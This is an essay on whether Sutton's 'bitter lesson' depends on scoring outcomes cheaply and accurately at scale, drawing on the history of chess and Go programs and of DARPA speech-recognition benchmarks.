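# Does the bitter lesson depend on being able to score outcomes at scale?

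## What the bitter lesson claims and what it means to score outcomes at scale

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that use more and more computation eventually beat methods that researchers build on human knowledge of the subject. The name comes from Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. The phrase is now in common use, and in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the host told Sutton it might be the one she heard most often in her meetings.

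As Breunig (2025) pointed out in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Sutton's examples come from fields where the objective is easy to quantify. A game of chess has a winner, and a computer can compare a transcript with the words a speaker said. If general methods win only in fields like these, the lesson depends on a condition that Sutton does not discuss, and we can conclude much less from it about work that is hard to score, such as running a company.

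### Sutton's argument

Sutton bases his claim on the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this trend as a generalisation of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Yet researchers tend to work as though their compute, the amount of calculation they can spend on training or running a system, were constant. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a slightly longer time than a typical research project takes, far more compute becomes available, and the methods that can use it gain the advantage.

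In principle a researcher could do both. In practice, Sutton argues, time spent on one approach is time lost to the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it worse at absorbing extra compute. He rests the case on four observations about the field's history:

- AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
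- This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
- In the long run it plateaus, and even inhibits further progress.
- Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's examples are computer chess, computer Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He writes that two methods, search and learning, "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation. Search means generating many candidate moves, answers or designs and keeping the best. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers so that its results on some objective improve.

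Readers disagree about how strong a claim this is. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's text supports only the soft reading. He confirmed this in the 2026 interview, saying that researchers do need fancy algorithms, provided the algorithms scale with computation.

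Search and learning, as defined above, both need a way to score outcomes, because search has to identify the best candidate and learning has to improve on an objective. Sutton doesn't state this requirement, and the words "score", "reward" and "objective" do not appear in the essay. He comes closest when he credits self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, with learning a value function (an estimate of how promising a position is), and when he writes that general methods must be able to find "good approximations", without saying what makes an approximation good. He is unlikely to have overlooked the requirement, because he had already argued in *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself.

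Sutton's 2026 restatement shifts the emphasis slightly. When Sequoia Capital asked him for the essence of the lesson, he said that researchers should not let human knowledge distract them and should focus on methods that scale with computation. One interviewer added "rather than scaling with data", and Sutton corrected this to "Rather than scaling with human input." The correction matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they first learn from huge quantities of human writing. Sutton counts them as a positive example of the lesson because they made enormous scaling possible, but also as a negative one because the internet is finite and relying on human writing eventually limits them.

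Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, then asked who judges the quality of synthetic data, which is training material that a program generates. He answered that people do, so the supply of human experts limits the whole approach. The host objected that the training results themselves show which dataset helped more. Javed replied that some human still has to work out what is worth generating. The two disagreed about where the score comes from and how much human labour it requires. Sutton's own recent talks explicitly include a score, in the form of rewards. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said that an intelligent agent should develop from actions, observations and rewards alone, according to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton").

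### Why search and learning both need a score

An evaluation signal is any score that a search or learning process can use to rank its attempts. It can be a win or a loss, the number of software tests a program passes, the distance between a prediction and the truth, or a person's rating from one to ten.

The idea that search needs such a signal is old. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, built it into their definition of a problem. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon (1976) wrote that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test. One of their examples is the equation AX + B = CX + D, where the test is to substitute a number for X and check whether the two sides are equal. For 5X + 2 = 3X + 10, the number 4 passes because both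 sides equal 22.

A crude generator for this problem produces numbers blindly and tries each one. A clever generator uses what people know about algebra. It subtracts the unwanted 3X on the right from both sides, removes the unwanted 2 from the left, divides by what remains in front of X, and reaches the answer without a wrong guess. Sutton's lesson is that as computation gets cheaper, crude generators, or ones that a machine has learned for itself, overtake the ones that people have filled with their own knowledge. The lesson is about generators, and the test does not change. A blind generator depends on the test more than the algebraist does, because the algebraist could skip the final check and still be right.

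Suppose a program generates N candidates, each with some true quality q, and returns the one with the highest score s. If s tracks q well, increasing N improves the result, because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten. But if s carries no information about q, the choice is effectively random, so generating a million candidates gives no better result on average than generating one, and the extra compute is wasted.

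Learning has the same requirement. Under the standard definition, from Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns if it improves with experience at some task, with respect to a performance measure P. Without P, there is no way to tell whether a change in the program is an improvement. Training a neural network today also uses the measure to determine each change. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates which direction to move each of the network's internal numbers (there may be billions) to improve the score, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats with a new score. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes this as another kind of search, in which people specify an objective, such as accuracy or a reward, and gradient descent searches the space of possible programs for one that does well on it.

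### When a score can keep up with compute

So some score is always present where search or learning works. This is close to true by definition, which makes it an uninteresting premise for the bitter lesson. It matters more what properties the score needs when the compute behind it grows a thousandfold.

The obvious constraint is the time that scoring takes. Suppose a program generates a million candidate answers and a person needs one minute to judge each. The judging takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight working years. An automatic test that takes a hundredth of a second per answer can score them all in under three hours on one processor, and adding a second processor halves the time. If compute doubles every year and people do the judging, they soon become the bottleneck.

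The effort needed to check an answer, compared with finding one, varies enormously between tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. People can reduce the work of checking by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a set of mathematics problems or a thorough set of tests for a piece of software. Each further attempt then takes almost no effort to check, though this preparation is also a way for human labour to return to the process after it is no longer used to generate answers.

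Accuracy also matters, because a checker, a procedure that tests whether an answer is right, can have a low error rate and still pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is right, and the checker passes every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, it passes 1,000 right answers and about 9,990 wrong ones, so an answer that passes has only a 9 percent chance of being right. Right answers are rarer on harder problems, which lowers that chance further.

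A learning system makes the problem worse because its errors do not stay random. If some type of wrong answer reliably passes, training makes that type more common. The result is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Breunig argues that gaming a chess match is harmless because the rules are airtight and a strange win still counts, but that the targets companies set for their staff are easy to game even before any machine optimises them.

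Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result correlates tightly with true quality, and the score ranks solutions by degree rather than only as pass or fail. Karpathy's shorter list covers the setting in which a system practises, which must allow a fresh start and many attempts, with an automated process to reward each attempt. Together, the lists suggest defining a scalable evaluation signal as one that is fast and automatic enough to keep up as compute grows, and accurate enough to remain useful when systems are optimised against it. Ranking by degree is helpful but probably not necessary because, as Wei notes, averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces a graded score.

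### Three strengths of the hidden premise

The claim that the bitter lesson depends on scoring can mean at least three things, some much easier to refute than others. Each version below includes the requirements of the one before it.

1. The computable version: there must be some objective that a machine can calculate.
2. The cheap version: the machine must be able to calculate it automatically, at whatever volume the available compute demands.
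3. The outcome version: the score must measure whether the work succeeded, and resemblance to what a human would have done does not count.

The modest version requires only that a machine can compute the score, and Sutton would presumably accept it. The blog post *Explaining Richard Sutton's AI Research Slogans* includes his slogan "Don't ask the agent to achieve what it can't measure". Even this requirement excludes some cases, because a machine cannot compute a score for an objective that nobody can state, and Breunig reports that most organisations he has met struggle to define their objectives at all.

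An outcome can be computable and still be hard to score at scale. In a diet trial, researchers can compute how many participants fell ill, but each number takes years and many volunteers to produce, so a thousand times more compute would barely increase the number of scores.

Two ways of scoring a chess program show what the outcome version adds. One counts how often the program picks the move that a grandmaster picked in the same position. The other counts how often it wins. Both are automatic and take little effort. But a program gets the highest score on the first measure by copying every grandmaster move, including the mistakes, and it loses points for finding a better move. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, describes the same contrast in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025). He says a developer can rate a system's finished spreadsheets until it learns to make good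 ones, instead of teaching it to build them the way a person would.

The outcome version also bears on what "human knowledge" means in Sutton's thesis. The ICLR essay points out that he was writing about knowledge that researchers put into their systems, which leaves out knowledge that arrives in the training material. A system scored on how well it matches human work takes in a lot of human knowledge, even if its designers build in none of their own. Whether its success counts for or against the bitter lesson depends on whether "human knowledge" means only what the designers build in or also what the training material contains.

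### A premise of the argument or a limit on its reach

Sutton argues that as computation gets cheaper, the methods that can use more of it will win. He leaves out a step, which is that the extra computation has to produce better play, better transcripts, or whatever other results the field is after. If it can do so only with a score, then scoring is a premise, and without it the argument gives no reason to expect general methods to win, however cheap computation becomes. A premise is different from a limit on where the conclusion applies, which identifies fields where general methods lose, or take a very long time to win, for reasons that may be unrelated to that step.

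Michael Nielsen's rough notes on the essay list several possible limits to the lesson. One comes from Danilo Rezende of the AI company DeepMind, who held that the lesson applies more where human knowledge of a domain "is weak or hard to express mathematically". In parts of physics, by contrast, researchers know exact symmetries, and building them in has made hopeless problems tractable. This limit concerns the quality of human knowledge rather than scoring. Another of Nielsen's examples is the factoring of large integers, where he judged that human understanding had brought far more progress than faster chips. Yet hardly any task is easier to score, since multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they give the original number. So the ability to score outcomes, even perfectly, does not guarantee that brute computation wins, and is at most a necessary condition.

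One clear win by a general method without a score of a given strength is enough to refute that version of the premise. A general method's failure where no score exists is weaker evidence for the premise, because such fields tend to lack other things too. The offices Breunig describes lack a firm definition of quality, but they are also short of data, since hardly anyone has recorded the interactions that produce the work. Sutton also claims only that general methods win in the long run, and Nielsen complains that "ultimately" might mean five years or a hundred. A field where human expertise still leads may therefore be one where general methods have not yet had enough compute.

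The lesson can be read in two ways. On the scoring reading, general methods win because their attempts can be scored automatically, accurately and in vast numbers, and extra compute is only as useful as the score that guides it. Where no such score exists, more compute should help little, and human knowledge should keep its advantage.

On the compute-and-data reading, progress comes from more compute and more data, and finding a usable objective is a minor problem that researchers can nearly always solve. Where general methods lag, the likely cause is a shortage of compute or data, and they should catch up as both increase.

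## Chess and Go, where the rules supply the score

Computer chess is Sutton's first example, and it is easy to score because the rules determine who has won. Claude Shannon wanted a test problem for machines that exercise something like judgement, and *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave the game's "sharply defined" goal, checkmate, as one reason to choose it. A program that has the rules can recognise checkmate by itself, so the score for a finished game is exact and takes almost no computation.

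### The result and the position score

A program has to choose its moves long before the game is over, though. In principle it could still rely on the result alone, by following every legal line of play to the end, scoring each ending as a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1), and working backwards to the present position. Shannon estimated how long this would take in chess. A player has about 30 legal moves at a time, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that examined a million of these lines every second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

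Chess programs therefore use a second score, an estimate of how good an unfinished position is. Shannon offered this one as an illustration:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, D, S and I for three kinds of weak pawn, and M for the number of legal moves. The king's 200 points make checkmate outweigh everything else. The piece values are common wisdom among chess players, and Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimates.

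The program looks some moves ahead and applies this position score where it stops. In Shannon's example, White has three moves. Black answers each with the reply that is worst for White, which leaves White with +1, −7 or −6, so White plays the first move. Searching deeper usually improves the choice, because the program plays out captures and threats that a count of pieces would misjudge. But unless the search reaches the end of the game, it can only find the move that leads to the highest estimate. If the estimate is too high for some type of position, the program will choose moves that lead to it.

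### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined the same two parts on a much larger scale. The builders' paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), reports that its 480 special-purpose chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match, with a sustained peak of 330 million. In three minutes the machine could search every line of play to a depth of about 12 half-moves, or six moves by each player, and it followed forcing sequences much further. These searches still fell far short of a whole game, so nearly every decision depended on the position score.

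That score was a sum of values for about 8,000 features of a position, the large majority of which the Deep Blue team created and tuned by hand. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others captured fine points of strategy. For example, a rook normally gains little from a file that its own pawn blocks, but Deep Blue gave it about half the usual credit if the pawn could open the file by capturing something. Campbell and colleagues write that this feature was critically important in the second game of the match.

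Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. The team then decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the position score, adding features to fix faults that appeared against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that they also changed some weights between games of the 1997 match. The team more than doubled the number of chips as well, so the two matches can't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better chess knowledge.

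Sutton's 2019 essay presents the 1997 match as a victory for massive search. That fairly describes how Deep Blue chose its moves, but people had designed how it scored the positions it searched. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credited the period's progress in game programs to a better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and faster hardware, which fits Deep Blue better than compute alone does. One small experiment gives some support to Sutton's view. When the team used an automatic method to set the weights for the pawns sheltering a king, it found that the hand-set weights had been systematically too low.

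### Sutton's verification principle

Sutton had drawn attention to Deep Blue's human-tuned score long before he wrote about the bitter lesson. Sutton (2001) argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system needs to be able to judge its own work if it is to succeed. If it can't, a person has to find and correct its mistakes. This reasoning underlies his verification principle, that a system can build up and keep only as much knowledge as it can check without human help.

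He illustrated the principle with the history of chess programs. Many early programs contained rules about what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There were too many kinds of position, and each new rule interacted with the others in ways the programmers had not foreseen, so the programs became brittle and needed constant maintenance. They soon lost out to programs that searched. A searching program needs no such rules, because it can check a move by working out where it leads.

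Deep Blue passed this test only for its moves. It verified that a move was good by showing that the move led to a good position, but it took its definition of a good position from people and never assessed that definition. Sutton contrasted it with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that assessed and improved its own scoring of positions.

He also noted that programs of the time almost never checked their knowledge of what their actions would do. In chess, a programmer can enter the consequences of every legal move accurately. Outside games this is rarely possible. Sutton's examples were whether a colleague will be in her office when he brings her a bagel, and how long it will take to drive to work. The rules of chess thus provide a perfect simulator as well as a score, and a general method that wins at chess has benefited from both.

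Sutton didn't think verification was easy to add outside games. In a note written the day before the essay, he observed that a piece of knowledge can be very short while the procedure for checking it is very complex (Sutton, 2001). Anyone can tell a system that there is a book on the table, but checking this involves the sights and sensations of picking the book up. He suggested that a robot could learn to recognise chairs by trying to sit on things and measuring its success. Without such a test, people would have to keep labelling chairs for it. His maxim "Never program anything bigger than your head" summed up his view that systems without such tests would always be limited to what people can monitor and understand.

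### How TD-Gammon learned from results

TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated the outcome of a backgammon position. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how it played both sides of each game. After each simulated dice roll, it scored every legal move and chose the one with the best estimate. Its weights were random at first, so its play was too, and its first games often took hundreds or thousands of turns. Games between people usually take 50 to 60.

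The difficulty is that the rules give one result per game, and the network has to learn a value for every position along the way. TD-Gammon used a method of Sutton's called temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate towards the next one. If the network gives White a 60 percent chance of winning, and a 70 percent chance one turn later, training nudges the earlier estimate upwards. After the last position, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. The full rule for changing the network's weights *w* is:

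$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Y<sub>t</sub> is the estimate at turn t, α sets the size of each correction, and the gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub> gives the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate at turn k. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. A correction affects only the latest estimate when λ is 0, and every estimate so far equally when λ is 1. Over many games, information about who won spreads from the final positions back to the opening.

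After 200,000 games of self-play, a version of TD-Gammon given only the number of checkers at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features. When Tesauro added those features to TD-Gammon, it became far stronger than any previous program. A later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Human knowledge still helped TD-Gammon, but as an input to learning, and the results of games determined how the network used it.

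TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For about 30 years, they had used a risky move called slotting for certain opening rolls. After TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, top players tried that move in tournaments, and slotting virtually disappeared.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from results

In Go, people had never managed to write a good position score in the first place. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, no one found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn the knowledge, initially from databases of human games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human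 Knowledge* (2017), trained it in a loop:

1. A neural network, random at first, takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the result (v).
2. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. Whenever a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages this into its rating of the moves that led there.
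3. The program turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities (π) and uses them to choose its move. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first guess.
4. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to find the winner. It then labels every position in the game with the result (z), +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
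5. Gradient descent adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π, and the improved network plays the next games.

The last step minimises this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.64. An estimate of 0.6 would have given 0.16. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search, and the third penalises large values of the network's internal numbers (θ). One game's result is an unreliable guide to a position, because the player who was losing may have won after the opponent blundered. But the estimate that minimises squared error is the average result, so over millions of games the network learns how often positions of a given kind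 lead to a win.

The search supplies a second training target, but it relies on the network's own estimates, and only the rules tie those estimates to winning. That was enough for AlphaGo Zero, after playing 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, to win all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network played 29 million games in about 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of the time. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same algorithm but also human games and hand-made features, was rated 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

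Silver and colleagues also compared a score based on winning with one based on resembling people. They trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves, and it remained better at this than the self-taught network. But the self-taught network beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of training. The choice of score therefore made a large difference to the strength of play, even though a computer could calculate both scores automatically.

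AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Little besides the rules changed from game to game, and games could now end in a draw, scored as 0. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, or roughly 1,360 games a second. A person judging one game a minute would have needed about 370 working years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, after four hours. In a later and longer match against Stockfish, it won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018).

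Applying the rules to score a finished game took almost no compute, but playing the game took a lot. The 2018 paper reports that 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games, while 16 chips of a newer type trained the network on them. With more chips, AlphaZero could have played and scored more games without any more work from people. Each improvement to Deep Blue's position score, by contrast, required someone to notice a weakness and think of a remedy.

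### Stockfish and Leela

When AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, Stockfish scored positions much as Deep Blue had, by adding up hand-written features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Its developers tested and tuned this score on a shared system called fishtest, which plays versions of the program against each other in tens of thousands of games, instead of relying on their own judgement to decide which features worked. So the program built on human knowledge also made heavy use of automatic results. Abundant game results help people choose among their own ideas as well as helping a machine learn, so their availability doesn't by itself explain why AlphaZero's learned position score won.

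Leela Chess Zero also learned chess through self-play from the rules alone. Stockfish beat it in a championship while still using a hand-written score, and shortly afterward adopted a small neural network whose design came from shogi programs. Breunig gives a tidier account, in which Stockfish's developers took over Leela's deep-learning technique, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela model, and crushed Leela overnight.

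Still, the small network made Stockfish much stronger. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a 60,000-game test in which the version with the network won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The program now examined a little over 50 million positions a second, half as many as before, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but it gained more from judging each position better than it lost by examining fewer. The Stockfish project reported that Stockfish 12, the next release, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor.

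These results contradict "more compute wins" if it means that the program with the larger network or the faster search should win. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish while examining 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, although each position required far more calculation from AlphaZero. Stockfish then improved while searching half as fast, using a network small enough to run on ordinary processors. Breunig sees this as a team rejecting the idea that bigger models are better and building something practical that runs on a phone.

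Stockfish is weaker evidence against Sutton because the network replaced its hand-written position score, the kind of human knowledge he expects to lose. The human-designed search survived, with its many special rules about which lines to skip, so the outcome is a mixture of both approaches. The network's training is also a small exception to the idea that learning needs real outcomes. The developers trained it on position scores that an engine had computed by searching ahead to a moderate depth, rather than on wins and losses. These scores take later moves into account, so they can be used to train a network that has to judge a position without searching. The developers then used the results of actual games to check that the training had worked.

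### The same win condition since 1950

The first chess programs already had access to the rules that score a game. Shannon wrote down +1, 0 and −1 for a win, draw and loss in 1950, 47 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov and 67 years before AlphaZero. Researchers had also tried learning position scores from results before 2017, and Silver and colleagues list several attempts in chess. NeuroChess (1995) learned to predict the outcome of games and won 13 percent of its games against an ordinary program, GnuChess. KnightCap (2000) reached the level of a human master, and Giraffe (2015), which learned through self-play, reached the level of an international master. Both were far weaker than the best programs with hand-written scores.

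Tesauro had foreseen some of the trouble. In backgammon, the dice push a learning program into new situations, help bring even random games to an end, and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. In chess, a program that plays itself may keep repeating a narrow set of bad games or shuffle its pieces forever, and moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss. He suggested adding artificial randomness. AlphaZero added random noise to its choice of moves and counted games that ran too long as draws. Its deep neural network could also represent much more complicated judgements than the earlier programs could, and its search averaged out many of the network's errors.

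AlphaZero's hardware was out of reach for researchers in the 1990s. The rules had always supplied an exact result that took little compute to check. AlphaZero depended on that result in every game it learned from, but the result's availability can't explain why the general method won when it did. The general method won once researchers had the algorithms and compute to turn millions of results into a position score better than the one people had written.

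## Speech recognition and computer vision, where people built the score

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, but no rules determine which words a person spoke or what a photograph shows. Scoring a transcript requires a record of what the speaker said, and scoring a description of a picture requires another description that somebody trusts. People had to produce these records for speech recognition and computer vision, the other two examples in Sutton's essay, so we can check whether the records existed before general methods won.

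### A contest without an agreed test

In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts its budget at $3 million a year. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy lists the main goals. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, work within a limited subject, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences.

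The results of this programme were less clear-cut than Sutton suggests when he describes it as a competition in which statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goals. It misinterpreted 5 percent of sentences and got 3 percent of words wrong. Harpy held every permitted sentence, with its pronunciations, in a single network and followed only the most promising paths through it. Its designers took the idea of the network from Dragon, a statistical system that James Baker had built at the same university, but left out Dragon's transition probabilities.

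Some of the evidence favours Sutton. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, against 69 percent for Hearsay-I, which combined separate modules of human knowledge. Dragon also ran five to ten times more slowly, so the method that did more computation was more accurate. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, called Dragon clearly the best system in the programme. But he was looking back more than 30 years, and he illustrated the 1970s task with sentences from a test that DARPA introduced in the 1980s.

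People could still disagree about the winner because they had never agreed on a test. According to the National Research Council, DARPA had not worked out the details of testing at the start, and one system was never tested. Harpy answered queries about documents, while another system, HWIM, took questions about travel budgets in a much freer grammar and understood about half of them. Carnegie Mellon tested its Hearsay-II system on sentences from the training data. Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the planned follow-on. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had complained in 1969 that the typical speech project was "an experience, not an experiment", and the dispute over Harpy supported his complaint. The 1970s contest is weak evidence for the bitter lesson, because it had no common score to show which method won.

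### The common task method

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the programme manager Charles Wayne with reviving the funding by emphasising evaluation, and add that no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time. His approach became known as the common task method. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, describes a common task as a formal, quantitative measure and shared training data, with an open competition to compare approaches.

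The early tests used a collection called Resource Management. Price, Fisher and Bernstein describe more than 21,000 recordings of 160 speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words suited to questions about naval ships. One sentence was "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The collection had separate speakers and sentences for training and testing. Because the speakers read prepared sentences aloud, nobody had to transcribe the recordings.

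Even so, the researchers had to agree on what counted as a word. Pallett (1987) set out the rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, such as counting "San Diego" as one word and the year 1987 as three. In that first round, each laboratory used its own scoring software. One wrote San Diego as two words, and another attached a number to "citrus" to mark its pronunciation, so a correct answer could look like an error. The National Bureau of Standards then wrote a single scoring program and distributed it to everyone (Pallett, 1988, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*).

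The program compared each transcript with the reference and counted three types of error: substitutions (S), where the system put a wrong word in place of the right one, deletions (D), where it missed a word, and insertions (I), where it added one. Dividing the total by the number of words in the reference (N) gives the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "How many ships were in the port on May third" and the system transcribes it as "How many chips were in port on May third". The system has substituted one word and deleted another, so its word error rate is 2/10, or 20 percent. Inserted words also count as errors, so a very bad transcript can score above 100 percent.

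This score has obvious faults. It penalises a lost "not" no more than a lost "the", and it counts "is not" as two errors if the speaker said "isn't". The software also aligns the two strings of words in whichever way gives the lowest penalty, which can hide mistakes. Pallett describes a simulation by Hunt in which a very poor system missed 26.9 percent of the words, but the software reported 0.16 percent. For a good system, the measured rates were nearly exact. In this respect the score became more accurate as systems improved, which is the opposite of what happens in overoptimisation.

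The organisers also tried to stop systems from improving on the test alone. Pallett warned in 1987 that testing many variants of a system on the same sentences amounted to training on them, and the bureau held back some recordings for later rounds.

Researchers who had at first resented official tests twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. A group could try an idea and keep it only if the error rate fell. The best techniques spread quickly between laboratories, although the National Research Council notes that this may have narrowed the range of approaches. When the systems had mastered read sentences, DARPA moved on to harder material. The lowest word error rate on news broadcasts fell from 16.2 percent to 13.5 percent in a year, according to Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*. Supplying the recordings became a job in itself.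 The Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because the lack of shareable data was holding research back, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

### Why hidden Markov models could use the recordings

A shared score helps anyone comparing two systems. It helped statistical systems more, because they could also learn directly from the recordings and transcripts.

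Baker, in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, treated recognition as a problem in probability: given the sounds, find the most probable words. Jelinek's group at IBM wrote the same idea as

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

where A is the sound and W is a possible string of words. P(A|W) measures how likely those words are to produce that sound, and P(W) how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose a sound fits "chips" slightly better than "ships", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If "ships" has a probability of 0.05 in questions about the navy and "chips" only 0.001, the products are 0.02 and 0.0005, and the system chooses "ships".

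A hidden Markov model supplies the first of these probabilities. It treats speech as a chain of states that nobody observes directly, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. Every hundredth of a second, the chain either stays in its state or moves on, and each state produces some sounds more often than others. Training begins with rough guesses for all these probabilities. For each recording, the algorithm uses the transcript and its current guesses to calculate how likely the speaker was to be in each state at each moment. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats. Each round makes the recordings at least as probable under the model as they were before.

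The algorithm needs to know which words a recording contains, but not when each sound begins and ends. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) point out in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that nobody had to mark up the individual sounds any more. Another thousand hours of transcribed speech improves the model's estimates without further work from a phonetics expert.

Hand-written rules cannot be fitted to data in this way. A phonetician might write a rule that an American "t" between two vowels often sounds like a "d". A scored test can show which recordings the system gets wrong, but a person has to work out the fix, as with Deep Blue's position score. Reddy estimated that the designer of a speech system faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, giving a million to a hundred million possible designs. The choices interacted, so testing any of them properly required a complete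 system, and his university built only a handful of those.

The training procedure adjusted the model to make the recordings more probable, without using word error rate. Researchers used the error rate to choose between models, much as Stockfish's developers used game results to choose between their own ideas. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers began developing training methods that aimed more directly at reducing errors only in the late 1980s.

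IBM at first expected grammar to help estimate the probability of the words themselves. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group instead counted how often each word followed the two before it in a large body of text. Nobody had to label the text because it already contained the next word, and this later became the basis of language models.

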